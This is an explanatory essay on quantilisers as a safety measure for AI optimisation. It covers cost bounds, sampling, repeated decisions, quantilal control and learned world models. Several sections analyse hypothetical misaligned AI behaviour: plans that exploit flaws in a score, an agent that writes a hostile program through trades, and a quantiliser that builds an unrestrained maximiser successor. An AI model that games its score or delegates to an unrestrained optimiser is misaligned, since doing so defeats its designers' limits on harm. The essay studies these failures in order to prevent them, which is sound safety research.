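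Setting q far too small lowers the guarantee much more than setting it far too large. With k = 0.01, the guarantee is about 1.7 when q is either 10 per cent or 1 per cent, not far below the best possible 1.94. At q = 0.1 per cent it falls to −6.6, whereas at q = 100 per cent, where the agent imitates the base distribution, it is −0.01. Designers who are unsure of k should therefore choose a larger q than their best estimate suggests.

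The designers will usually be unsure about k, because it depends heavily on rare disasters. If 1,000 draws from the base distribution all turn out harmless, the designers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a disaster is below about 0.3 per cent. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 could make a disaster with that probability certain. Showing by trial alone that the probability is below 10^−9 would take about three billion harmless draws, so in practice the designers have to rely on other reasons for trusting the base distribution.

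Quantilising is also unnecessary if hidden costs can't be large. Carey notes that when no plan's hidden cost exceeds c, a maximiser guarantees its top score minus c. A maximiser that found the plan scoring 15 would guarantee 15 − c, which is better than the quantiliser's 3.09 unless c is more than about 12. The case for quantilising therefore depends on possible harms being far larger than any score a plan can achieve.

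### Sampling instead of ranking every plan

A quantiliser doesn't need to rank every plan, which no computer could do for 10^50 plans. A comment on *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilisers, describes how to build one from a language model or another imitator of people. The designer draws many sample plans, scores them to estimate the threshold, and then keeps drawing until a plan exceeds it. With q = 0.001, this last step takes about 1,000 draws on average. If the designer sets the threshold too high, the real q is smaller than intended, and the limit on cost is correspondingly weaker.

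The commenter's simpler alternative is best-of-N sampling. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × γ(a). The best of 1,000 draws therefore has the same 1,000-fold limit on hidden cost as a quantiliser with q = 0.001. Its average score is 3.24, compared with the quantiliser's 3.37, because about 37 per cent of the time none of the 1,000 draws is in the top 0.1 per cent.

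Another commenter suggests drawing N plans and picking at random from the top fraction q, and remembers that this approximation has good guarantees but not how good. The limit on cost holds exactly. Each of the N draws is plan a with probability γ(a), and the agent picks any given draw with probability at most 1/(qN), so plan a's total probability is at most γ(a)/q. The only loss is a small drop in score. Picking at random from the best ten of 10,000 draws gives an average score of about 3.35.

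LessWrong describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Given the sampling methods, that seems too pessimistic when someone already has a base distribution to sample from and a way to score the samples. The hard part is getting a trustworthy base distribution.

A reader of *Explained Simply* asked whether a clever system could fill the top share with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. This wouldn't work because q is a share of probability, and the ranking system doesn't control the distribution that the plans come from. Splitting a plan into a thousand variants only divides its base probability among them.

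### Ten bits of selection

Choosing q = 0.001 is like discarding the worse half of the candidates about ten times, since log2(1/0.001) is about 10. Choosing one plan out of 10^50 equally probable ones takes about 166 halvings. Gillen relates this count to researcher Vanessa Kosoy's measure of intelligence, which is higher when a smaller share of random policies do at least as well as the agent. He suggests that a quantiliser with q = 0.001 and a human base distribution is roughly as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns against trusting the comparison too much.

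The limit applies to good plans too. If one research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some disease, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most once in a million tries, however high it ranks. Someone answering Altair's question pointed out that a person who wants an AI system to cure cancer wants it to do something unlikely, and so can't also restrict it to doing likely things.

A 2021 LessWrong post by itaibn0 went further, arguing that a quantiliser is equivalent to an optimiser with a bounded amount of output. It argues for each direction of the equivalence.

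- Take the best plan that someone can describe in n bits. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, that plan has a probability of at least about 2^−n, give or take a constant factor. A quantiliser with a q of that size will therefore do at least as well as a maximiser restricted to n bits.
- Now fix a long list of plans drawn from the base distribution. Roughly one in 2^n is in the top share 2^−n, so a maximiser can name one of them by giving its position in the list, which takes about n bits. It will therefore do at least as well as a quantiliser with q = 2^−n, give or take a few bits.

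The claim about scores holds up well in the example. A maximiser with ten bits can choose among 1,024 plans from the list and scores 3.25 on average, slightly below the matching quantiliser's 3.37. With eleven bits it can choose among 2,048 plans and averages 3.44, so it needs less than one extra bit to match the quantiliser.

itaibn0 concludes that quantilising is a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's input and output and were mostly dissatisfied with that idea. This doesn't follow, since the equivalence concerns scores and not hidden costs. What ten bits can do depends on what they choose between. If they pick a position in a list of 1,024 plans that people might carry out, the maximiser's hidden cost is subject to the same kind of limit as a quantiliser's. If they are the start of a computer program that the machine then runs, no base distribution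 limits anything.

The argument does work against quantilisers with a bad base distribution. A distribution that favours short descriptions might give a fair probability to "write a maximiser and run it". One that picks motor commands uniformly would leave a robot twitching aimlessly unless q were extremely small. Human behaviour is a much better base distribution. If people steering a robot by joystick make coffee half the time, a quantiliser with q = 25 per cent can succeed nearly every time while using only two bits of selection.

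The two agents may also differ in practice. A maximiser confined to a ten-bit channel still searches for whatever raises its score, which could include ways around the channel. An agent that draws 1,000 plans from an imitator and ranks them doesn't run that search.

The usual method of fine-tuning language models limits selection differently. According to a commenter on *Explained Simply*, the training reward includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the ideal result of such training is optimal by its own criterion. The penalty applies to the average number of bits, whereas a quantiliser limits the number for every plan. If scores are normally distributed, the penalised rule can match the quantiliser's average score of 3.37 using only 8.2 bits on average. But it makes a plan that scores 6 about two million times as likely as before, while the quantiliser makes it 1,000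 times as likely. If disasters are concentrated among the highest scores, the penalised rule is far more likely to pick one.

### When quantilising fails

Armstrong described several ways in which a quantiliser can choose badly even if the limit on harm holds. For a numerical example, suppose that almost all plans in a base distribution score 0 and one per cent are skilled plans that score 3, all without causing harm. One plan in a million exploits a flaw in the score. It scores 6 but has a hidden harm of 100, so its true value is −94. In the last column of the table, the only change is that each skilled plan has a hidden harm of 10.

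| q | How often the agent picks an exploit | Average true value | Average true value if skill is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 in 500,000 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | 2.99 | −7.0 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 100 | 2.03 | −7.9 |
| One in a million | Always | −94 | −94 |

When q is 50 per cent, the agent mostly picks mediocre plans, and when q is one in a million, the top share contains only exploits. A wide range of values in between works well, but the designers can't find it from the scores alone, which don't show where the hidden harms begin.

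No value of q works in the last column, because every plan with a high score is also very harmful. Armstrong says this mainly means someone chose a terrible score. A quantiliser reduces the effect of rare errors in the score, but it doesn't help when the score is wrong about most of the plans it ranks highly.

Armstrong also considered an agent that draws from all plans scoring within some percentage of the best score. This agent is less likely to pick mediocre plans but more likely to have only harmful ones to choose from. In the example, where the top score is 6, a 50 per cent margin includes the skilled plans, but a 10 per cent margin leaves only exploits.

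He thought this version would work best when people know that a safe plan scores close to the maximum. For example, the agent's score might be the number of paperclips, capped at one, and its designers could leave it some steel, machinery to melt and stretch the steel, and a pair of manipulator arms. People can see how to make a paperclip from these, so the agent should have at least one safe plan that scores close to the maximum, and probably many similar ones.

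Capping the score helps an ordinary quantiliser too, as long as it chooses among tied plans in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. If the score in the example stops at 3, the exploits tie with the skilled plans, which are 10,000 times as common. Even with q at one in a million, the agent then picks an exploit only once in 10,000 tries. If it instead breaks ties in an arbitrary order, it might rank the exploits first and pick one every time.

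### Cutting off the very top

Altair asked why a quantiliser should draw from the highest-scoring plans at all, when those are the ones people worry about. It could instead draw from plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the plan at the 99th.

Under Taylor's assumptions, leaving out the top 1 per cent of plans only makes things worse, because the adversary can put errors on the remaining plans too. The agent then spreads its probability over 9 per cent of the base distribution instead of 10. With standard normal scores, the average score falls from 1.75 to 1.65, while the limit on hidden cost rises from 10-fold to 11-fold. Always choosing one fixed plan is worse still, because the adversary can concentrate all its allowed error on that plan.

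A cut-off helps when the designers know more than the average error and have reason to think the errors are concentrated among the top-ranked plans. An answer to Altair accepts a cut-off for tasks such as stacking blocks, where an ordinary good plan is enough and most of the danger comes from freak plans at the 99.99th percentile. In the exploits example, leaving out the top one in 100,000 plans removes every exploit with no loss.

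Whether a cut-off helps also depends on the tail of the error distribution. In the earlier comparison, removing the top 1 per cent of plans from the top 10 per cent that a quantiliser draws from raises the average true value by about 0.07 with Pareto errors and lowers it by about 0.08 with normal errors. When a reader of *Explained Simply* proposed drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile, someone replied with a different objection, that in most cases there will be bad plans in that range too.

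Randomising protects designers who don't know which plans their score overrates. If they know the full distributions of true value and error, they don't need to randomise, because they can calculate the best percentile and always take the plan there, as Gillen says in his reply to Altair. But he warns that the best percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, particularly that of true value. His team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, was testing such cases, and *AISC team report* (2023) describes its aim as investigating variations on the original quantiliser.

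### Deriving the cut-off from the errors

Gillen's soft optimisation makes the cut-off depend on how uncertain the agent is about each plan. He objects that Taylor's cost limit is a poor way to choose q, because designers don't know the hidden cost or how much of it would be too much. His agent has a probability distribution for each plan's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is narrow for familiar plans and can be wide for unfamiliar ones.

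The designers also need to know how reliable these distributions are. For each plan, they take minus the logarithm of the probability density that the agent gave to the true value, then average this over plans from the base distribution. The average is small if the agent usually considered the true value likely. Suppose it is at most B. Gillen gets B from a generalisation bound, which limits a learned model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get such a bound is to test the model on examples kept out of training.

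The derivation then follows Taylor's.

1. For any rule that reweights the base distribution, define q as the average weight divided by the largest weight. For an ordinary quantiliser this is the usual q, and expected cost again rises at most 1/q-fold.
2. Treat the agent's inaccuracy as the cost. Minus the logarithm of a density can be negative, so add a constant C that is just large enough to prevent this. The average inaccuracy over the plans that the agent picks is then at most (B + C)/q − C.
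3. Consider every possible assignment of true values that respects this limit, and find the one that is worst for the agent.
4. Choose the rule whose worst case is best.

A rule that stays close to the base distribution has a large q, which leaves the adversary few assignments to choose from. A more selective rule has a higher average score but gives the adversary more assignments to choose from. In Gillen's simulated examples, the best rule is often a quantiliser, but when the estimates for the highest-scoring options are too noisy, the best rule excludes those options.

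The cut-off appears because, for the same added inaccuracy, the adversary can lower a plan's true value further when the estimate is more uncertain. If the agent's estimates are normal, lowering a plan's true value by e adds e²/(2s²) to the inaccuracy, where s is the standard deviation of the estimate. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 3 with s = 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 4 with s = 2. If the adversary can add 0.5 to the inaccuracy of either, it can lower the familiar plan to 2.5 and the unfamiliar one to 2, so the plan with the higher estimate has the worse guarantee. In Taylor's version, an error of a given size counts equally towards the adversary's limit on either plan if their base probabilities are equal, so uncertainty makes no difference. When Gillen's agent, like Taylor's, is given only a limit on the average size of the error, the best rule is always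 an ordinary quantiliser.

Bounds of this kind can be very loose. Gillen cites one that allows an error rate of about 16 per cent for a program that reads handwritten digits, although the program's actual rate is about 1.8 per cent. In his own examples, he set the bound at more than ten times the actual expected loss. A loose bound makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be, but not so cautious that it is useless. In the earlier table for ordinary quantilisers, assuming a k of 0.01 when 0.001 would be enough lowers the guarantee from 2.72 to 1.94.

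One reader objected that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so what matters is whether that problem is the right one. Gillen agreed, and said the new part of his proposal is a problem people want solved, with a bound designers can determine without simply guessing a number. Another reader thought the method limits the damage from errors in the score but doesn't eliminate it. Gillen agreed with this too, because even a soft optimiser slightly favours plans it overrates.

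The same reader pointed out that the operators of any quantiliser can always get a little more out of it by making q a little smaller. Each step does little additional harm, so they may notice that they have gone too far only once the bad plans dominate. In the example with the exploits, reducing q from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowers the average true value from 2.99 to 2.03, while the average score rises from 3.00 to 3.03. Operators who watched only the score would see an improvement. Gillen hopes that people will be less tempted to change a q that was calculated than one that somebody picked by hand.

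## Does the guarantee survive long plans?

A quantiliser's limit on hidden harm covers a single draw from one base distribution. If an agent quantilises separately for each decision, the limits multiply. MIRI acknowledged this weakness when it announced Taylor's paper, writing that ordinary quantilisers "behave poorly in repeated games".

### Two games

Taylor had already given an example in a forum post that LessWrong dates to September 2015. In each of two games, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution makes every number equally likely. An agent with q = 12.5 per cent, or one eighth, could apply its rule in either of these ways:

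- It quantilises each game separately, so it names a random number between 0.875 and 1 in both.
- It quantilises the pair, so it draws at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average. The agent that quantilises each game separately produces one every time, so its expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution. The agent that quantilises the pair produces one once in eight tries on average, so its expected cost is eight times that of the base distribution.

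Quantilising each game separately does give a higher average total, 1.875 instead of 1.67. But an agent that quantilised the pair with q = 1/64 would have the same 64-fold limit and a slightly higher average total, 1.88. For example, it would accept 1 and 0.83, which add up to more than 0.9 and 0.9. The agent that treats the games separately accepts 0.9 and 0.9 but rejects 0.83 whatever it names in the other game.

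An agent can act one step at a time and still keep the limit for the whole plan if it takes its earlier steps into account. In the two games, it would pick each possible first number as often as that number comes first among the accepted pairs. It would then pick the second at random from the numbers that bring the total to at least 1.5. After naming 0.7, it has to pick a number from 0.8 to 1, but after naming 0.9 it can go as low as 0.6.

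### Fifty steps

If the planner with 50 decisions quantilises each one separately with q = 0.5, it picks at random from the best five of the ten options at every step. Each step can double the hidden cost, so the limit for the whole plan is 2^50, or about 10^15, times the cost of the base distribution. A disaster that the base distribution causes less than once in 10^15 plans could become certain. If the base probability of a disaster is 10^−9, the limit on its probability reaches 100 per cent after 30 steps.

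Quantilising whole plans with q = 0.001 keeps the limit at 1,000, but it allows only about ten halvings across 50 decisions, or 0.2 bits of selection per decision. To stay within the same limit while quantilising each decision separately, a planner would have to keep the top 87 per cent every time. With ten equally likely options, it would never choose the worst and would choose the next worst a bit less often than the rest.

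The table compares these rules when each option adds a fixed amount to the score.

| Rule | Limit on hidden cost, relative to the base distribution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision separately, q = 0.5 | 10^15 | 5.5 |
| Each decision separately, q = 0.87 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Whole plans, q = 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.4 |

Quantilising whole plans earns about twice the score for the same limit. It also reaches an average of 5.5 with a limit in the tens of millions, far below 10^15. The planner does better because it can make up for a poor option at one step with good options at others, as in the two games.

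When an agent quantilises each decision separately, its guarantee also depends on how the designers divide up the task. If a robot chooses ten motor commands a second with q = 0.5, the factor in its guarantee reaches 2^50 in five seconds. If it chooses one command a second for the same job, the factor takes 50 seconds to get that high.

Quantilising whole plans only postpones the problem if another plan follows. If an operator runs the planner every day with q = 0.001, the limit rises to a million after two days and 10^21 after a week. To keep the limit at 1,000 for a year, the operator would have to treat the whole year as one plan and spread ten halvings over 18,250 decisions.

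### When costs add up

Separate quantilising would be much safer if the hidden harm of a plan were the sum of the harms of its steps. The expected harm of each step, and therefore of the whole plan, would then be at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution, however many steps there were. With q = 0.5, the planner's 50 decisions would together do at most twice the expected harm under the base distribution, instead of up to 10^15 times.

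This assumption of additive costs is reasonable for some harms. If a robot waiter spills a drink on one in a thousand trips, each spill costs about the same whatever happened on earlier trips. Quantilising every trip with q = 0.5 could at most double the expected cost of spills.

Taylor uses the example of an AI system that trades shares to show how badly the assumption can fail. Every minute, the system either buys or sells one Google share, and the base distribution gives each action a 50 per cent chance. Another computer happens to record the trades in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. Once the file contains a million bits, after nearly two years of round-the-clock trading, the computer runs it as a program.

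If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI system, the computer will start that system. No single trade is unusual, because the base distribution would make it half the time. But random trading has only a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of producing a particular file, and the trader produces it every time. Assuming that harm adds up across trades would therefore give the wrong bound, that the trader is at most twice as harmful as random trading. A quantiliser that treated all million trades as one plan with q = 0.001 could make the file at most 1,000 times as likely as random trading does, so it would practically never produce it.

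Taylor doesn't think that quantilising each trade separately would lead to this outcome. If the trader ranks each trade by the profit it makes in that minute, the file's contents will follow the share price and the file probably won't run. But with two equally likely actions and q = 0.5, the top half contains only the better action, so the quantiliser always takes it. If it ranks trades by their effect on the final total, given how it will trade later, it maximises over the entire sequence and would write a harmful program if that raised its score. The protection therefore comes from ranking each step by its immediate result, which also makes the agent poor at long tasks.

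Taylor suspected that separate quantilising is usually harmless and asked whether some condition weaker than the original limit could allow it while still ruling out the program. Such a condition would have to permit harms that interact a little, since few real harms are exactly additive.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended the additive case to tasks in which each action affects what the agent can do next. She used a finite Markov decision process, a standard model with a limited number of situations and actions. The chance of moving to each new situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Every situation has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. Later steps count slightly less than earlier ones.

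In place of a base distribution over plans, the designers supply a base policy, which is a trusted rule for choosing actions. They also supply η, a limit on the average hidden penalty under that policy. An adversary may distribute the penalties over the situations in any way that respects this limit. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it does best against this adversary. She proves that it maximises

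guaranteed value = average reward − η × (largest ratio)

The ratio is the share of time the agent spends in a situation divided by the share the base policy spends there, with later steps given less weight. If the agent visits a situation that the base policy never reaches, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

For example, a courier's base policy takes the road on 90 per cent of trips and a shortcut on the other 10 per cent. A road trip earns 1 and a shortcut trip earns 2. An agent that always takes the shortcut does so ten times as often as the base policy, so its guaranteed value per trip is 2 − 10η. Imitating the base policy guarantees 1.1 − η, so always taking the shortcut has the better guarantee only when η is below 0.1. The ratio of 10 stays the same whether the agent makes 50 trips or 5,000, but without additive penalties the limit for 50 trips would be 10^50.

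A quantilal policy can't generally be described as a draw from the top share, because situations constrain each other. For example, an agent may have to pass through a mediocre situation to reach a good one. Quantilal policies still resemble ordinary optimal ones in several ways. When the weight of later steps shrinks by a constant factor, there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the present situation, not on how the agent got there. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to randomise. Which policy is quantilal can also depend on where the agent starts, since the starting point affects where the base policy would have gone.

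Finding the policy isn't much harder than ordinary optimisation. Kosoy first showed how to approximate it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of calculations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then proved that a planner can also calculate it exactly in polynomial time.

In the share trader example, whether the method penalises the harmful program depends on what the designers record in each situation. If a situation records only the latest trade, the trader that writes the program spends at most twice as long in any situation as the base policy does, and the method treats it as nearly safe. The method can penalise the program only if the situations record the contents of the file, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible files. Even a polynomial-time algorithm is impractical for a problem that large. The 50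 decisions raise the same difficulty if they all interact, because the planner then has to distinguish nearly 10^50 situations.

### Tasks that need an improbable plan

Keeping the limit for the whole plan also restricts what a quantiliser can achieve. Suppose an agent must get all 50 decisions in a task right, and the people behind the base distribution get each decision right with the same independent probability. The table shows how often each kind of agent succeeds, assuming successful plans score higher than failed ones.

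| Chance that people get a decision right | People complete the task | Quantiliser of whole plans, q = 0.001 | Quantiliser of each decision, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 7.7 per cent | Always | Always |
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent | Always | Always |
| 85 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 30 per cent | Always |
| 80 per cent | 0.0014 per cent | 1.4 per cent | Always |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^12 | Always |

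Quantilising whole plans is very useful on tasks that people occasionally manage, but nearly useless on tasks that they almost never do. Its success rate falls from certainty to about one in 70 as people's accuracy drops from 90 to 80 per cent. An agent that quantilises each decision separately succeeds in every row, but only because it can make a plan up to 2^50 times as likely. That is enough to make extremely improbable plans common, and these could include harmful ones.

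The person who told Altair that curing cancer requires unlikely actions drew the same contrast between chaining together 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile of what people do, and choosing a whole plan at the 99th percentile. The chain soon leaves the range of human behaviour, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. They thought that moderation at every step might still have benefits that nobody understands yet. That hope is reasonable, but it can't replace a limit on harm, and the share-trading example is a reason to be wary of it.

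Arbital raises a similar objection about outcomes. It describes a quantiliser that compares its results with what would happen if it did nothing, and avoids narrowing down the future too much, even to reach a very good one. If a good long-run future is very improbable without its intervention, it would aim to fall short of that future. The objection is especially serious when the agent is meant to prevent a disaster that is otherwise likely. Taylor left open whether an organisation could use a quantiliser to greatly reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down dangerous AI projects.

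A better base distribution helps more than a smaller q. If designers raised the base distribution's accuracy on each decision from 80 to 90 per cent, the quantiliser of whole plans would go from rarely completing the task to always completing it, while the 1,000-fold limit stayed the same. They might raise accuracy by drawing plans from experts, or by letting people check and correct each decision before the next. However, they would have to show that disasters are still rare in the new distribution.

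### Butterfly effects

Long plans create another difficulty if the base distribution is full of hidden harm. Taylor suggested that most ordinary actions might turn out very good or very bad because small causes can have large, distant consequences. A person who leaves home a minute late might cause a fatal accident or prevent one. The harms and benefits may cancel on average, but Taylor's limit applies only to the harms. She worried that a quantiliser might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

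Suppose that each plan in the base distribution has a hidden value of either +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. The average hidden value is 0, but the expected hidden cost is 500, because half the plans do 1,000 units of harm. For a quantiliser with q = 0.01, the limit on expected hidden cost is 100 times that, or 50,000. No plan can do more than 1,000 units of harm, so the limit rules nothing out. The same is true for every q of 0.5 or less.

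A useless limit is not itself evidence that quantilising does harm. If hidden value is unrelated to the score, half the plans in the top share have a hidden value of +1,000 and half have −1,000, just as in the base distribution, so the expected gain of 500 still offsets the expected loss of 500. Quantilising lowers the expected hidden value only if high-scoring plans are more likely than other plans to have harmful side effects.

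Even a weak correlation would matter, though, because the hidden values are so large. With normal scores, plans in the top 1 per cent score about 2.67 on average. If the average hidden value changes linearly with the score, its average among these plans is the correlation × 1,000 × 2.67. A correlation of −0.001 therefore cancels the gain in score, and a correlation of −0.01 makes the average plan worth about −24. Detecting a correlation of −0.001 reliably would require measuring the distant effects of at least four million plans. A correlation of +0.001 would double the gain, so the calculation gives no reason for caution unless there is a reason to expect one sign over the other.

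There can be such reasons. For example, a plan that makes money quickly may leave out the favours and repairs that people ordinarily do along the way, if the score doesn't count them. The plan would then keep its ordinary harms but lose its unscored benefits, which is the pattern Taylor feared. Accidents of timing, however, have no obvious connection to profit.

The objection also depends on who can predict a plan's effects. Taylor measures the harm of a plan by how much worse its expected true value is than that of doing nothing. Effects that nobody can predict average out in that expectation and add nothing to the harm. Her objection therefore includes the condition that a superintelligent system could predict whether an ordinary action will turn out well or badly. If nobody could, the plans in the example would all have an expected hidden value of 0, and the limit would be 0 too. The difficulty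 is greatest for effects that a very capable planner could foresee but the designers could not, because the designers can't include them in the score.

### When to maximise, quantilise or imitate

The score leaves out part of a plan's true value, called the implicit reward. In a February 2019 post, Carey generalised the problem by allowing this reward to be positive as well as negative. The designers know only that it averages at least −k under the base distribution. The rule with the best worst case then depends on how good or bad a single plan's implicit reward can be.

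The table applies his results to normal scores with k = 0.01 and a best plan that scores 15. The quantiliser uses q = 2.6 per cent, the best choice for this k when hidden effects can only be harmful.

| Hidden effects that are possible | Guarantee from maximising | Guarantee from quantilising | Guarantee from imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefit | About −10^48 | 1.94 | −0.01 |
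| Harm up to 10, benefit of any size | 5 | −7.7 | −0.01 |
| Harm up to 20, benefit of any size | −5 | −17.7 | −0.01 |
| Harm and benefit of any size | None | None | −0.01 |

The first row is Taylor's case, where quantilising is best. Imitation would be best if the scores were nearly all the same, because quantilising would add risk for almost no extra score. If the base distribution had no hidden harm, the agent could safely take the highest-scoring plan that the distribution produces.

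Unlimited hidden benefits change this, because the adversary can use them to offset harm in the base average. It can give every plan in the top 1 per cent a hidden value of −1,000 and every other plan about +10.1, so that the base average is 0. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then loses 1,000 on every draw. Multiplying all the hidden values by a million makes the loss a million times larger without changing the average. Only an agent that samples plans exactly from the base distribution is sure to have an expected hidden value of 0.

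If there is a maximum harm but no maximum benefit, the adversary can impose that harm on whichever plans the agent favours. The agent may as well either choose the top-scoring plan or imitate. An ordinary quantiliser is never the best choice here, because it risks the same loss as the maximiser for a lower score.

Carey thinks it is generally unrealistic to assume a limit on harm, because an AI system's actions could do astronomical good or harm. For a fully general, autonomous task, he favours the model in which both are unlimited, citing Taylor's butterfly effects. Under that model, imitation is the only rule with a guarantee. He finds some consolation in this because it supports research on systems that copy human reasoning, such as brain emulation. The drawback is that these systems could think faster than people but not much better.

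For narrower tasks, Carey considers quantilising plausible if several conditions hold:

- Doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor is enough.
- The people who set the task put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations.
- The agent doesn't make very large, unseen benefits less common.
- The score rises enough among the better plans to make it worth departing from imitation.

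He concluded that the jury was still out on whether any realistic and important task meets them.

Carey's argument for imitation is weaker than it looks because it concerns guarantees, not expected results. By the same reasoning, people who work more carefully than usual have no guarantee, since they might lose some enormous benefit of carelessness, but nobody treats that as a reason to be careless. The lack of a guarantee matters when there is some reason to expect hidden harm to be more common among high-scoring plans, for example because the score has loopholes. Distant effects with no known connection to the score don't give such a reason.

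### Would a quantiliser build a maximiser?

An agent could complete a long plan by building another agent and leaving the rest to it, and that second agent might be a maximiser. MIRI's answer is that the base distribution can make delegating to a maximiser improbable. According to Arbital, the key idea of quantilising is similarly that a quantiliser "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer".

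This answer works for a single draw over whole plans, and it depends on the probabilities. Suppose people would build a maximiser in 1 case out of 2,000 and a quantiliser in a different 1 out of 2,000, and both kinds of plan score higher than doing the task directly. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 then draws only from these plans and builds a maximiser half the time. With q = 0.0005 it builds a maximiser every time, because building a maximiser has a higher expected score than building another quantiliser.

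Using human behaviour as the base distribution isn't a reliable safeguard either. People can't rewrite their own decision rules the way a program can, so their actions provide little information about that kind of self-modification. But people do write software that searches for the highest score, and if the base distribution describes AI engineers at work, building such an optimiser could be an ordinary action.

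The guarantee is weaker still for an agent that quantilises each step separately. Writing a maximiser takes many small steps, each a line of code that an engineer might type. If 50 such steps each have a base probability of one half, the whole program has a base probability of about one in 10^15. An agent that ranks each step by its effect on the final score and uses q = 0.5 could still take all 50. It would then have written the share trader's program, this time deliberately.

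Demski and Garrabrant make a more basic objection, that quantilising probably doesn't "tile". A decision rule tiles if an agent that follows it has reason to pass it on to the agents it builds and to improved versions of itself. A quantiliser ranks plans by their expected score, and preserving its rule doesn't add to that score. It would rank building a successor that always takes the top plan above building an otherwise identical one that randomises. This is compatible with what MIRI and Arbital claim, because the base distribution can make delegating to a maximiser rare even though the ranking favours it.

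Arbital suggests requiring an agent to count the optimisation done by anything it builds as part of its own. Building a powerful maximiser would then break the agent's limit, even if building it took very little effort, while building an agent as mild as itself might be acceptable. Arbital presents this as a goal for a solution and doesn't give a way to measure it.

### Giving the agent a reason to randomise

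*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a mathematical forum post, traces the objection to the way an ordinary agent evaluates random choices. If an agent uses one fixed scoring rule, a random mixture of plans scores the average of the plans in it, so the mixture can be best only if all of those plans score equally. A quantiliser that averages 2.3 but could take a plan that scores 15 would gain 12.7, by its own scoring, if it rewrote itself to stop randomising and take that plan.

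The post replaces the fixed score with a set of possible true scores. The agent judges each way of choosing a plan by whichever score in the set rates it lowest. For a quantiliser, the set contains every score that differs from the known one by no more than some amount on average over the base distribution. Judging by the lowest rating amounts to facing Taylor's adversary, so the agent does best by spreading its choice over many plans.

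With an average difference of 0.01, the worst case is 1.94 for the quantiliser in the table above and about −10^48 for the maximiser. An agent that compares these worst cases has no reason to become a maximiser. It randomises because that is the best choice given its doubts about the score, so a more intelligent version with the same doubts would also randomise.

A long plan also requires the agent to keep its rule as it learns what has happened. The post proves that the agent can update the set so that, judging from the beginning, it never expects to gain by having its later self optimise something else. Awkwardly, with this way of updating, what the agent should do after one series of events depends on what it would have done after others.

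For example, suppose the true score might value either harvests or wildlife, and the agent must choose a policy for both wet and dry years. If its policy protects wildlife very well in wet years, the worst case overall is probably the score that values harvests, so the agent should concentrate on harvests in dry years. Its choice in a dry year therefore depends on what it would have done in a wet one. The planner with 50 decisions might have to keep track of a vast number of histories that never happened.

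One reader argued that the post's assumption about average error hid most of the difficulty. If that assumption holds, an ordinary quantiliser over whole plans is already protected, because plans that build a harmful optimiser must be very improbable under the base distribution. The hard part is finding a base distribution for which it holds. The reader thought that simple distributions over programs don't clearly separate programs that create optimisers from the rest, so programs that create optimisers will make up most of the highest-scoring region.

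As a workaround, the reader suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar plans and familiar states of the world, and having the agent assume much worse results whenever a plan crosses one. The agent could then reject a dangerous successor because it would lead to an unfamiliar state of the world, without recognising it as an optimiser. But the boundaries around states of the world apply no matter who causes the change, so the agent would also have an incentive to stop people from doing things that lead to unfamiliar states.

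## What goes wrong when the world model or the base distribution is learned?

The guarantees so far assume a trustworthy world model and base distribution, but both are hard to find. A real planner usually learns its world model from records of what followed past actions, and its base distribution from records of what people did. These records cover ordinary situations well and unusual ones badly, and a rule that ranks plans tends to favour those that lead to unusual situations.

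### How one-step errors compound

Most learned world models predict one step at a time. To score a plan of 50 decisions, the model predicts the result of the first, treats that prediction as the new starting point, and repeats. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard proof of how errors build up. Suppose that each single prediction is off by at most ε, and that the model multiplies any difference between two starting points by at most L. If the error after k steps is e_k, the next step enlarges it to at most L × e_k and adds a new error of at most ε:

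e_(k+1) ≤ L × e_k + ε

The first prediction starts from the true state, so e_0 is 0, and the error after K steps is at most ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)). The table shows this upper bound when each prediction is off by at most 0.001.

| L | Limit on the error after 10 steps | Limit on the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 1.3 million |

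Real errors stop growing once they are as large as the range of possible states, so the last figure means only that the limit no longer rules anything out. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), values of L above 1 are normal in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects. For the pinball game, where L is at least 5, the error in the first prediction accounts for about 80 per cent of the limit. A model that made one small error in its first prediction and none afterwards would lose track of the ball almost as quickly as one that made a small error at every step.

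A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model can score long plans. In the benchmark *SmallWorlds* (2025), the model MoSim had relatively low error over short periods, but its error grew exponentially as the predictions got longer. The total error of three other models changed less. One suggested explanation is that they gradually lose information about the particular path and predict from the general dynamics instead. This kind of error is less harmful to a planner, because a vague forecast gives it little to exploit.

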